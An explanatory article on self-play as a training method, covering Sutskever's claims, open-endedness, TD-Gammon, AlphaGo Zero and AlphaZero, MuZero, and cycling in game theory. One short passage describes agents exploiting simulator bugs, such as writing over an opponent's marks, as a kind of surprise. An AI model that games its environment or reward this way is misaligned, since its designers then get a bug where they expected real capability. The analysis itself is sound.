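# Self-play as a route to open-ended capability gains, and its power to surprise its designers

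## What self-play is and what is claimed for it

Self-play is a way of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system through contests with itself or problems it sets for itself. The opponent may be the same program, an earlier version of it, or a copy that learns alongside it. Because the opponent improves along with the learner, the training gets harder at roughly the pace the learner can handle. Programs trained this way have matched or beaten strong human players at Go, chess, StarCraft II and several other games. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, which write and solve their own problems in mathematics and programming. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program dates from the 1950s.

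### The terms, in one small game

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the *agent* is the program that chooses where to put the next mark. Its *policy* is the rule that sets the probability of choosing each free square in any given position. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numbers. The *reward* is the score that training is meant to increase, here +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

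*Reinforcement learning* is trial and error guided by that score. In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a 2018 lecture at MIT, Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and then research director of the AI company OpenAI, summarized the method. It adds some randomness to the agent's actions, compares the result with what the agent expected, and, if the result was better, changes the policy to make those actions more likely. An agent that happens to open in the centre and then wins more often than it expected will open there more often, without anyone having to tell it which moves were good.

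Self-play needs a way to determine who won. Sutskever pointed out that the textbook account of reinforcement learning is incomplete because it assumes that the environment provides the reward, whereas people have to work out from what they see and feel whether things went well. In a board game, the rules define a win, and a few lines of code can check for one, such as three crosses in a row in tic-tac-toe. This is partly why games suit self-play, but many of the things people would like AI to do have no such check.

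Noughts and crosses is also a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. It has a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Two players who never blunder draw every game, and neither can win by changing strategy while the other keeps playing soundly. An agent that plays this well can't be beaten, and its games against itself end in the draw it already expects, so it has almost nothing left to learn from the recipe above.

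### Where the opponent comes from

In the simplest form of self-play, one policy plays both sides. In noughts and crosses, for example, the same network places both the noughts and the crosses, and is trained on the experience from both sides. Because both sides use the same policy, they are evenly matched throughout training.

Designers can instead pick the opponent from a store of past versions, or train several agents in parallel and have them play each other. In noughts and crosses, for example, an agent that has learned to beat the latest version must also keep beating earlier ones, and it faces opponents with habits other than its own. This takes more computing, because designers must store and run all those opponents, but it makes it harder for the agent to win by a trick that works only against its current self.

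The remaining form of self-play doesn't involve a match. A *proposer* sets problems and a *solver* answers them, and one model can fill both roles. In noughts and crosses, the proposer might lay out a half-finished board and ask for a move that forces a win. If the proposer were rewarded whenever the solver failed, its best choice would be a board with no winning move, so the designer has to reward problems at the edge of what the solver can do. Hughes and colleagues, who trace such setter-solver systems to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, describe the aim as tasks that stay "forever challenging yet learnable". The designer also needs a *verifier*, which decides whether an answer is right. Checking an answer is trivial in noughts and crosses but not for a question about history or strategy.

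Evidence about one of these forms does not automatically carry over to another. A zero-sum match between two players has built-in scoring and gives each side a reason to make things hard for the other. With a proposer and a solver, people have to design both the scoring and the incentives, and they can get either wrong.

### Sutskever's case for self-play

The boldest early statement of what self-play might do comes from an email that Sutskever sent on 12 June 2017 to Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, and Elon Musk, then the company's co-chair. It became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2024) printed it on 13 December 2024 in a blog post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, that answered Musk's latest filing. (A collection of the correspondence, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, accordingly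 lists it among the messages from OpenAI's posts, apart from those in the court documents.)

Sutskever made two arguments under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). The first is that agents in a shared environment will get exactly the right level of challenge from their rivals, however clever or stupid they are. Children find one another's company challenging, he wrote, and so would a group of superintelligences. He concluded that the "solution" to self-play is to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". The second argument is that self-play yields "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy.

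Both arguments have a gap. Simple rules can produce a complex best strategy, as they do in Go, but noughts and crosses has simple rules and a simple best strategy, so how much self-play can produce from simple rules depends on which game people choose. An evenly matched rival gives a player a reason to improve, but not the means. Two beginners who play chess only with each other may stay evenly matched and bad for years. Sutskever is more careful on this point in the abstract of a talk from the same period, *Meta Learning and Self Play*, which promises "a potentially indefinite incentive for improvement" rather than indefinite improvement.

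A month after the first email he attached dates to the idea. On 12 July 2017 he wrote to Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment might use enough computing for a real chance of AGI, given the right algorithm, and that researchers would find the algorithm within two to four further years of experiments "in a competitive multiagent simulation". That points to somewhere between 2023 and 2025. What happened by then looks different: Hughes and colleagues, writing in 2024, credit the surge in general abilities mainly to models trained on data from the whole internet, which is about as far from "nothing" as training data gets. The July email also contains an early warning. OpenAI's program for the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 had just beaten the team's best human tester, yet people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly". (Eight days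 later Sutskever reported that they no longer could.)

The central idea of Sutskever's 2018 MIT lecture is that self-play can "turn compute into data". Most machine learning needs a stock of collected examples, whereas an agent that plays itself makes its own, and faster computers make more of them. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, had learned the game without any outside data. OpenAI's Dota program had gone from random moves to beating the world's best one-against-one players in about five months. Sutskever illustrated the rising difficulty with a film of an iguana escaping from snakes, as an example of an arms race that pushes both sides to improve, "potentially without bound". The email omits the word "potentially".

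Sutskever also showed an experiment in which OpenAI put two simulated humanoids in a small ring and rewarded each for pushing the other out. They started with no knowledge of wrestling, standing or balance. After training them, the researchers removed one and applied large random forces to the other, which stayed on its feet. Sutskever took this as a hint that self-play can teach broad skills, but he added that it is hard to control which ones. He thought the biggest open question was how to get from what the agents learn in their own contest to tasks that people specify and find useful.

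Sutskever then extended the argument from single games to societies of agents. He suggested that human brains grew quickly over the past two million years because standing in the tribe came to matter more for survival than lions and tigers did, and he cited one paper on a similar development in apes and birds. If the parallel holds, a large enough society of agents should develop language, negotiation, trade and politics. He then made a claim he called speculative, that the agents should become competent very fast if such a society is a plausible place for general intelligence to emerge and if the rapid progress of the Dota program carries over to it. Neither condition follows from the wrestling or Dota results, and he presented no experiment on either in the lecture.

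By 2020 Sutskever's emphasis had moved to surprise. In *How to Build AGI?*, a clip from his interview with Lex Fridman on the AI Podcast, Sutskever, who would later voice doubts about self-play, said that building an AGI would take deep learning plus some further ideas, including self-play, because it "can surprise us in truly novel ways". His examples were the Dota program, OpenAI's agents that played hide-and-seek, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for several board games. He meant surprising solutions that are also useful, since a random surprise is worth little. Fridman objected that the results all came from simulations or very constrained physical settings. Sutskever answered with OpenAI's robot hand, which had learned to handle a Rubik's Cube entirely in simulation and then coped with a real one. This is a fair reply to the point about simulation, but it is weak support for self-play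 because the hand had no opponent.

### Three claims, and three meanings of "surprise"

These statements claim that self-play needs no human data, that it can keep improving an agent without limit, and that it can surprise the people who build it. The claims are easy to confuse, but noughts and crosses shows that the first can be true without the other two. An agent can learn to play the game perfectly from only the rules and its own games, so it needs no human data. But once it plays perfectly it can't improve any further, and its play won't surprise anyone who already knows the game.

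Even in Go, where the claim of "no human data" looks safest, a program that has never seen a human game still depends on people for the rules, the scoring and the simulator. Hughes and colleagues add that the rules of a game make the search for new strategies manageable, and that people find the results interesting largely because people invented the game. One can still accept the claim for Go, as long as it refers only to examples of human play.

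Self-play can stop producing gains for at least two reasons. There may be nothing left to learn in the game, as happens with noughts and crosses, or the learner may stop improving while there is still plenty to learn, for example because its network is too small. A society of agents might escape the first limit, since its members keep changing the problem for one another, but this does nothing to remove the second.

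"Surprise" covers three different kinds of event. In the first, an agent finds a strategy that the rules allow but nobody foresaw. In the discussion after his lecture, Sutskever described a professional Dota player who had tested OpenAI's program for a long time, copied one of its tricks, and used it to beat a better professional. This is only an anecdote, but it is the right sort of evidence, because a trick that works for one human against another is evidently good Dota and does not depend on a quirk of the program.

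An agent may also exploit a mistake in the simulator. Suppose the programmer of noughts and crosses forgot to forbid marks on occupied squares. Self-play would sooner or later turn up the "strategy" of writing over the opponent's noughts, and the agent would become very good at it. This surprises the designer too, and it shows how thoroughly the search works, but what it found is a bug. (OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents produced surprises of both sorts.)

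An agent may also acquire an ability that works outside the game. Only this kind of gain bears directly on general intelligence, and it is the hardest to show. The wrestler that kept its balance under random pushes is a modest example. Its opponent had pushed it throughout training, so the test was new but not very different from what it had practised.

### Open-endedness, and who is watching

Hughes and colleagues define a system as *open-ended* from the perspective of an observer if and only if the sequence of artifacts, or things it produces, is both novel and learnable. In self-play, the artifacts can be the successive policies that the program goes through in training.

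The formal version imagines an observer who has seen every artifact up to time $t$ and uses them to predict the artifact that appears at a later time $T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over chance. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, choose any future artifact, and a still less predictable one will come after it. The system is learnable if

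$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

That is, an observer who has watched for longer always predicts a given artifact better.

Novelty and learnability are both required because a system can have one without the other. A television showing random noise is learnable, since the viewer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, but after that it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

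Both formulas depend on the observer, so the same training run can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues use Go as an example. Strong human players find the policies of DeepMind's AlphaGo novel, because it wins with moves that professionals would rarely choose, and learnable, because people improve by studying them. An oracle that already knew the Nash equilibrium strategy for Go could try to predict how often each version of AlphaZero would win against it. No version would ever be novel to the oracle, so for the oracle the system is not open-ended. AlphaZero becomes novel to an average player earlier in training than it does to an expert, but at some point it stops being learnable for the average player, who can no longer work out how its strange moves might improve their own play.

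So a program may go on getting stronger after it has stopped being open-ended for the people watching it. A system could also satisfy the novelty condition for ever with novelty that shrinks towards nothing, because the condition requires a later artifact to be less predictable but sets no minimum for how much less. Open-endedness in this sense is therefore not the same as growing "without bound".

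Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned from an automatic sequence of tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limits of the task space and of the agent's network. Their definition also doesn't require breadth. AlphaGo qualifies as open-ended for human experts, but Hughes and colleagues say that self-play of this kind cannot by itself produce discoveries that combine insights from distant fields.

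## How a program improves by playing itself

Besides an evenly matched opponent, a self-play program needs a way to find better moves than the ones it already plays. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned from how its own forecasts changed during a game. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero searched ahead and then trained its network to imitate the search.

### Why close games teach most

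Suppose a program plays a game without draws and wins with probability $p$. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The best forecast before the game is then $p$, so a win beats the forecast by $1-p$ and a loss falls short of it by $p$. Reinforcement learning works from these gaps, and their average square is the variance of the result:

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

If a player wins with probability $p$, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$. It peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and falls to about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%. A beginner who loses 99 games out of 100 to a grandmaster learns little from the results, because good and bad attempts nearly all end in a loss. The formula is symmetrical, so a program that wins 99 games out of 100 has the same problem.

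In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) use the same quantity, $p(1-p)$, to pick training tasks for a single agent. They call it the *learnability* of a task and interpret it as the chance that the agent succeeds, and so has a success to learn from, multiplied by its remaining room to improve. They found that several established methods for picking tasks often favoured ones the agent had already mastered. Agents did better in simulated robot navigation and grid worlds when trained on tasks with high learnability instead.

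The effect is stronger when training compares several attempts at one problem, as it often does with language models. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance of this as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the number of attempts and $p$ is the chance that each one succeeds. With eight attempts, that is less than 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, and about 92% for one it solves 1% of the time. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) reports that 50% worked best among the several target success rates tested.

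An even match may not always be best. High $p(1-p)$ has been proven to give the fastest improvement only for a very simplified kind of learning, as *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) points out. High variance also doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. For example, two people who bet on coin tosses always have a variance of 0.25, but they never get better at it.

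Against a fixed opponent, a learner passes through the useful range only once, as it goes from losing nearly every game to winning nearly every game. When one network plays both sides, they improve together, so the chance of winning, $p$, stays near 50%. Draws weaken this effect. If a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the variance of an even match is 1 minus the share of draws. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so the variance is zero.

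### TD-Gammon and the dice

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing itself. Given a board position, the network produced estimates for four outcomes: a normal or double-value win for either side. To choose a move, the program scored every legal move and played the one with the best expected result for the side whose turn it was. It played both sides this way, starting from random weights (the adjustable numbers in the network).

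The result of a backgammon game arrives only after dozens of moves, and it doesn't show which of them mattered. *Temporal-difference learning* gets round this by using each forecast to correct the ones before it. Suppose the network puts White's chances at 60% in one position and at 50% in the next. The drop of ten points counts as an error in the earlier forecast, and training lowers that forecast a little. Tesauro's rule for changing the weights $w$ was

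$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k .$$

Here $Y_t$ is the forecast at step $t$, $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the change, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction to move the weights to raise the forecast at step $k$. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At 0 it changes only the latest forecast, and at 1 it changes all the earlier ones at full strength. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$. This result is the only information in the calculation that doesn't come from the network's own forecasts, and over many games its influence spreads back towards the opening.

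Tesauro admitted that the method looked unpromising. Random players are terrible, and their games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Yet within a few thousand games the network had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed checkers and not leaving its own exposed. After 200,000 games, a small network that received only the raw board position played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games.

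Without human knowledge, TD-Gammon reached a strong intermediate level. The versions that challenged the world's best players also used features that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon, such as measures of how well a position blocks the opponent. Version 2.1, which also looked a little further ahead, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Its unusual moves later changed how experts play.

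Tesauro thought the dice partly explained the program's success. Random rolls take the program into positions it would not have chosen, so it explores more of the game. Without them, he warned, a self-taught program might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on some "horrible strategy" that works against itself in those positions. Dice also help ensure that games between random players end. They make the forecasts easier to learn too, because a small change on the board usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas a chess position is won, lost or drawn under perfect play.

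This is plausible, but Tesauro did not test it by removing the dice. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* describes a program from the same period that offers some indirect support. Go has no dice, so the designers had to make the program choose some moves at random. Their simplest network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak Go program. But Go also differs from backgammon in many other ways, and a network they designed to suit Go learned far more efficiently.

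Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a competitive backgammon player without temporal-difference learning, which is better evidence that the learning rule was not the whole explanation. They started with a champion whose weights were all zero and improved it by hill-climbing, keeping changes that did well against the current champion. If such a crude method works, backgammon itself must be unusually well suited to self-play.

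### AlphaGo Zero, step by step

Programmers could write rough rules for judging a position in chess, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found rules that worked for Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and learned by repeating a cycle of search, play and training.

The cycle starts with a neural network $(\mathbf p,v)=f_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is a board position and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The list $\mathbf p$ gives a probability for each move, as a first suggestion of what to play. The number $v$ is a forecast of the result for the player to move. Results here range from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, as in the later program AlphaZero.

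Before each move the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. For every move $a$ in a position $s$, the tree stores the network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of visits so far $N(s,a)$, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions that followed. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score. In the form given in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), the part of the score that drives exploration is the second term here:

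$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

The $Q$ term favours moves that have turned out well in the search so far. The other term favours moves that the network suggested, and it shrinks each time the search visits the move, so that the search also tries moves it has neglected. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it. The program then passes the value back along the path, changing its sign at every turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Older Go programs judged such positions by playing fast random games to the end. Silver and Hassabis (2017) say in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new program dropped this step.

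After a fixed number of simulations, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities,

$$\pi(a)\propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}.$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the *temperature* $\tau$ controls exploration. At $\tau=1$, each move's probability is proportional to its number of visits, and when $\tau$ is near 0, the most visited move has almost all the probability. The program draws each move for both sides from $\pi$ until the game ends, then applies the rules to get the result $z$.

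Training then changes the weights to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ is the squared error of the forecast, so reducing it pulls $v$ towards the actual result. The middle term is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search visited often, so reducing it pulls $\mathbf p$ towards $\boldsymbol\pi$. The last term penalizes large weights, which discourages the network from fitting quirks of particular games. The constant $c'$ sets the strength of this penalty. The next round of games uses the updated network, so the search starts from better move probabilities and forecasts.

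### One position through one cycle

The numbers in this example are invented. A position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and its forecast for the position is $v=0.1$. The search runs ten simulations with $c=1$. To keep the arithmetic short, every simulation through A returns 0 and every simulation through B returns +0.4.

At the start all three scores are zero, and the program breaks the tie in favour of A, which the network ranks highest. After three simulations through A, its score is $0.7\times\sqrt3/4\approx0.30$, while B's is $0.2\times\sqrt3\approx0.35$. The fourth simulation therefore goes through B and yields a value of +0.4. This raises B's score to $0.4+0.2\times\sqrt4/2=0.60$, against 0.35 for A. Five of the remaining six simulations go through B and one goes through A.

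| Move | Network before | Visits | Search result $\pi$ (with $\tau=1$) | Network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.20 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The program happens to pick B and wins, so $z=+1$. The forecast error is $(1-0.1)^2=0.81$. The middle term of the loss is $-(0.4\ln0.7+0.6\ln0.2)\approx1.11$. Training moves the probabilities to those in the last column and the forecast to 0.15, which lowers the two terms to about 0.72 and 0.98. The next time this position occurs, the search will reach B on its third simulation instead of its fourth. A real search runs hundreds of simulations, and its values change as it goes deeper, but each cycle shifts the network in the same way.

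If the program had lost the game, the target for $v$ would have been −1, but the targets for A and B would still have been 0.4 and 0.6. The move probabilities are trained on the search rather than directly on the result, unlike in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, so the argument about $p(1-p)$ applies mainly to the forecast. Each game gives a new set of search probabilities at every position but only one result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) identifies the small number of independent results as a possible bottleneck, because it can slow the training of the forecast on which the search depends.

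### Why the search beats the network

Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and its successors, calls the search a "policy improvement operator" in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. A network combined with search plays better than the network alone. Training the network to imitate that combination lets the next search start from a higher level. Two beginners who play only each other may lack a stronger player to learn from, but AlphaGo Zero's network has one at every move, which is the network itself with more time to calculate.

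The search can improve on the network's first suggestion because it adds facts that the suggestion lacks. It applies the rules exactly, so the positions it examines can arise in play, and it uses the true result if a line reaches the end of the game. It also averages many forecasts. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that errors in the forecasts tend to cancel out in the average, whereas the search used in conventional chess programs can carry the biggest error through to the choice of move.

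However, the program won't necessarily improve in every position. If the value of +0.4 for move B were wrong, the search would still recommend B, and training would make the network more likely to play it. Training would correct the error only if the program played B and lost often enough for the forecast to fall. If the program, playing as its own opponent, never found the refutation, the error could remain. Antonoglou says that AlphaZero fixed AlphaGo's blind spots, but people have since found ways to beat very strong Go programs.

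AlphaZero also needed a source of randomness to replace the dice in backgammon. Tesauro had guessed in 1995 that self-play in games without chance would require external noise. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, then picks each move with probability proportional to how often the search visited it. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

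### Games, hours and chips

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per search, according to 2024 lecture slides from the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology. Silver and Hassabis report that the program then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days of training, it also surpassed AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. It needed only four of Google's specialized chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), to play.

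AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each game. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far and replaced it only when a new one won 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero kept a single network per game and updated it continually. It also allowed for draws and stopped relying on the symmetry of the Go board, which chess and shogi lack. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the training games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks. The opponents in the table are the champion chess program Stockfish, the champion shogi program Elmo, and two earlier versions of DeepMind's Go program.

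| Program | Training games | Training time | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100 wins against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

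The short training times are misleading unless you account for the hardware, because nine hours on 5,000 chips amounts to about five years on one chip. The Go result is also weaker than it looks. DeepMind had eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer than three days, and Silver and colleagues did not repeat the longer training.

A year later, DeepMind published a fuller evaluation in *Science* that confirmed the overall picture. The Next Web (2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest, and that it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo. It won 61% of its Go games, after training for 13 days instead of 34 hours. In chess, it won a smaller share of games than in the first match but still rarely lost.

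The chess match also shows how much the network contributes to the search. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, although the two ran on very different hardware. With a good first suggestion from the network, the search can skip most of the bad moves.

### What takes the place of human games

The rules of Go determine who would win from any position if both sides played perfectly, but there are far too many continuations to check them all. Self-play estimates the answer by calculation, roughly as long division works out digits that the two numbers already fix. What Sutskever called "something out of nothing" therefore comes from the rules and a lot of computing. Silver and colleagues list what else people gave AlphaZero, which was little more than a grid layout for the board and moves, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length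 of games.

The search depends on having exact rules. In chess, a program can work out precisely what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. If its rules were slightly wrong, it would examine positions that can't arise, and training would then teach the network to choose moves based on them. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a robot on a slippery floor or a company planning a price cut.

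The simulator has to be fast as well as accurate. Without a fast simulator, a program can still learn by trial and error, but it gets far fewer trials. AlphaZero played its 44 million chess games in nine hours, or about 1,360 games a second. At a minute per game, a single machine playing them one after another in the physical world would take 84 years. Tesauro saw this advantage of games early and contrasted it with financial markets, where a learner may have only a fixed amount of historical data.

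Training also needs an unambiguous winner, because the result $z$ is the only outside check on the network's forecasts. If a fallible judge decided the result, the term $(z-v)^2$ would train the network to predict the judge's decisions. The search would then favor positions that the judge overrates, and more training could make this worse. Mathematics can provide an unambiguous result outside games when a computer checks formal proofs, as in DeepMind's AlphaProof.

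Finally, computing power largely determines how far self-play gets. The Go learner of the early 1990s had the exact rules, simulator and clear winner that make self-play possible, yet its basic network barely beat a weak program after 659,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played only about seven times as many games in its first run, but it had a much larger network and ran 1,600 simulations for each search, while the older program looked one move ahead.

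DeepMind's MuZero removed the need to give the program the rules for its simulations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how it turns what it observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into an internal summary and learns to predict how that summary changes after each action. At each imagined step of its search, it also predicts the reward, the value of the position and the best moves. The model only has to capture what the search needs, not the whole board or screen. MuZero kept superhuman performance in Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a collection of Atari video games.

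MuZero removed the need for a simulator inside the search. It still had to learn its model by playing a very large number of times in the real game or an exact copy of it, and the game still had to supply the score. A learned model also brings a new risk, since the search may exploit an error in the model and choose a plan that works only in the model, until further experience corrects the error. The Atari results are evidence for planning with a learned model, not for self-play, because in those games the program plays for points rather than against a copy of itself.

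## Why self-play can go in circles, and how varied opponents prevent it

In chess and Go, a program that beats its previous version is usually better against other opponents too, but this isn't true of every game. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by always finding the best reply to its latest self. If it starts with rock, the next three versions play paper, scissors, and then rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before it, yet after three rounds of training the agent is back where it began.

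*Cycling* can happen even when every round finds the best possible reply, because each version trains against a single opponent and retains nothing about the others. In rock-paper-scissors, a version that learns to play scissors beats the previous version's paper but loses to the rock of two versions ago.

### Replying to the whole record

In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed *fictitious play*, in which a player chooses the best reply to the average of all past play instead of to the latest move. After one rock, the best reply is paper. After one rock and one paper, the best reply is still paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors are equally good.

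In the table, the player switches to the new move whenever there is such a tie. The last column gives the *exploitability* of the record, which is how much the best possible opponent would win per game, on average, against someone who picks moves at random in those proportions. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Games so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
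| 3 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 28 | 36% | 32% | 32% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.01 |

Other ways of breaking ties can slow this down. Only the average approaches one third for each move. The player's latest choice is still just rock, paper or scissors, which is easy to beat, so a program that learns this way has to keep the average and play from it.

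### What an equilibrium guarantees

A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. More generally, an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game scores at least zero on average against any opponent, provided the game is symmetrical, for example because the players take turns going first. Two players using equilibrium strategies score zero on average against each other. If another strategy scored more than zero on average against an equilibrium strategy, one of them could gain by switching to it, so the pair would not be in equilibrium.

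In games such as chess and poker, an equilibrium player also wins on average against opponents who make certain mistakes, but it doesn't adapt to exploit them. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, the equilibrium player only breaks even, but a player who noticed the habit would win every game with paper.

Some forms of self-play do reach an equilibrium. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges to one in two-player zero-sum games, and *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games* notes that this holds from any starting point. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, combined fictitious play with neural networks. In Leduc poker, a very small version of the game, their method approached an equilibrium while common reinforcement learning methods diverged.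 In Limit Texas Hold'em, which people actually play, it came close to the best programs of the time, which relied on a lot of expert knowledge.

The guarantee does not hold when the players' interests partly coincide. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points, the loser gets 1, and both get nothing if they make the same move. The players still compete for the 2 points, but both want to avoid a match. From some starting moves, fictitious play in this game cycles for ever.

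Playing an equilibrium strategy may not help in such games anyway. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who learned one among copies of itself will crash among drivers who learned the other. Agents that have to cooperate with people face the same problem. With three players, even in a zero-sum game, two can change their strategies together at the expense of the third. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely agents that learn together become fitted to one another's habits, and found that the problem gets worse as each agent sees less of its surroundings.

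### Transitive and cyclic skill

Most games are neither pure rock-paper-scissors nor a simple ladder of ability. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that one can split any game of the kind named in their title into a ladder and a set of cycles. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the advantage of agent $v$ over agent $w$, for example its chance of winning minus 50%. A game is *transitive* if every agent has a rating $f$ that explains all the results:

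$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w).$$

It is *cyclic* if every agent's advantages and disadvantages cancel out over the whole set of opponents $W$:

$$\int_W \phi(v,w)\,dw=0\quad\text{for every } v.$$

In an invented example, agent X beats Y in 80% of games, Y beats Z in 80%, and X and Z are even. An agent's advantage over another is its win rate minus 50%, and its rating is its average advantage over all three agents, counting itself. X's rating is 10 percentage points, Y's is zero and Z's is −10. The differences between these ratings give predicted advantages of 10 points for X over Y, 10 for Y over Z and 20 for X over Z. Subtracting these from the actual advantages of 30, 30 and 0 leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which X leads Y, Y leads Z and Z leads X, each by 20 points.

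Self-play works reliably on the transitive part of a game, where beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones. On the cyclic part, a gain against one opponent comes with a loss against another. It is hard to distinguish the two parts from only a few results. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better move.

### The spinning top

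Plain self-play did very well in Go and chess, even though cycles are easy to construct. The shape of the games people enjoy may explain why. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that, if height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling among equally strong strategies, these games are thin at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top. There are few ways to play superbly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many ways to be mediocre.

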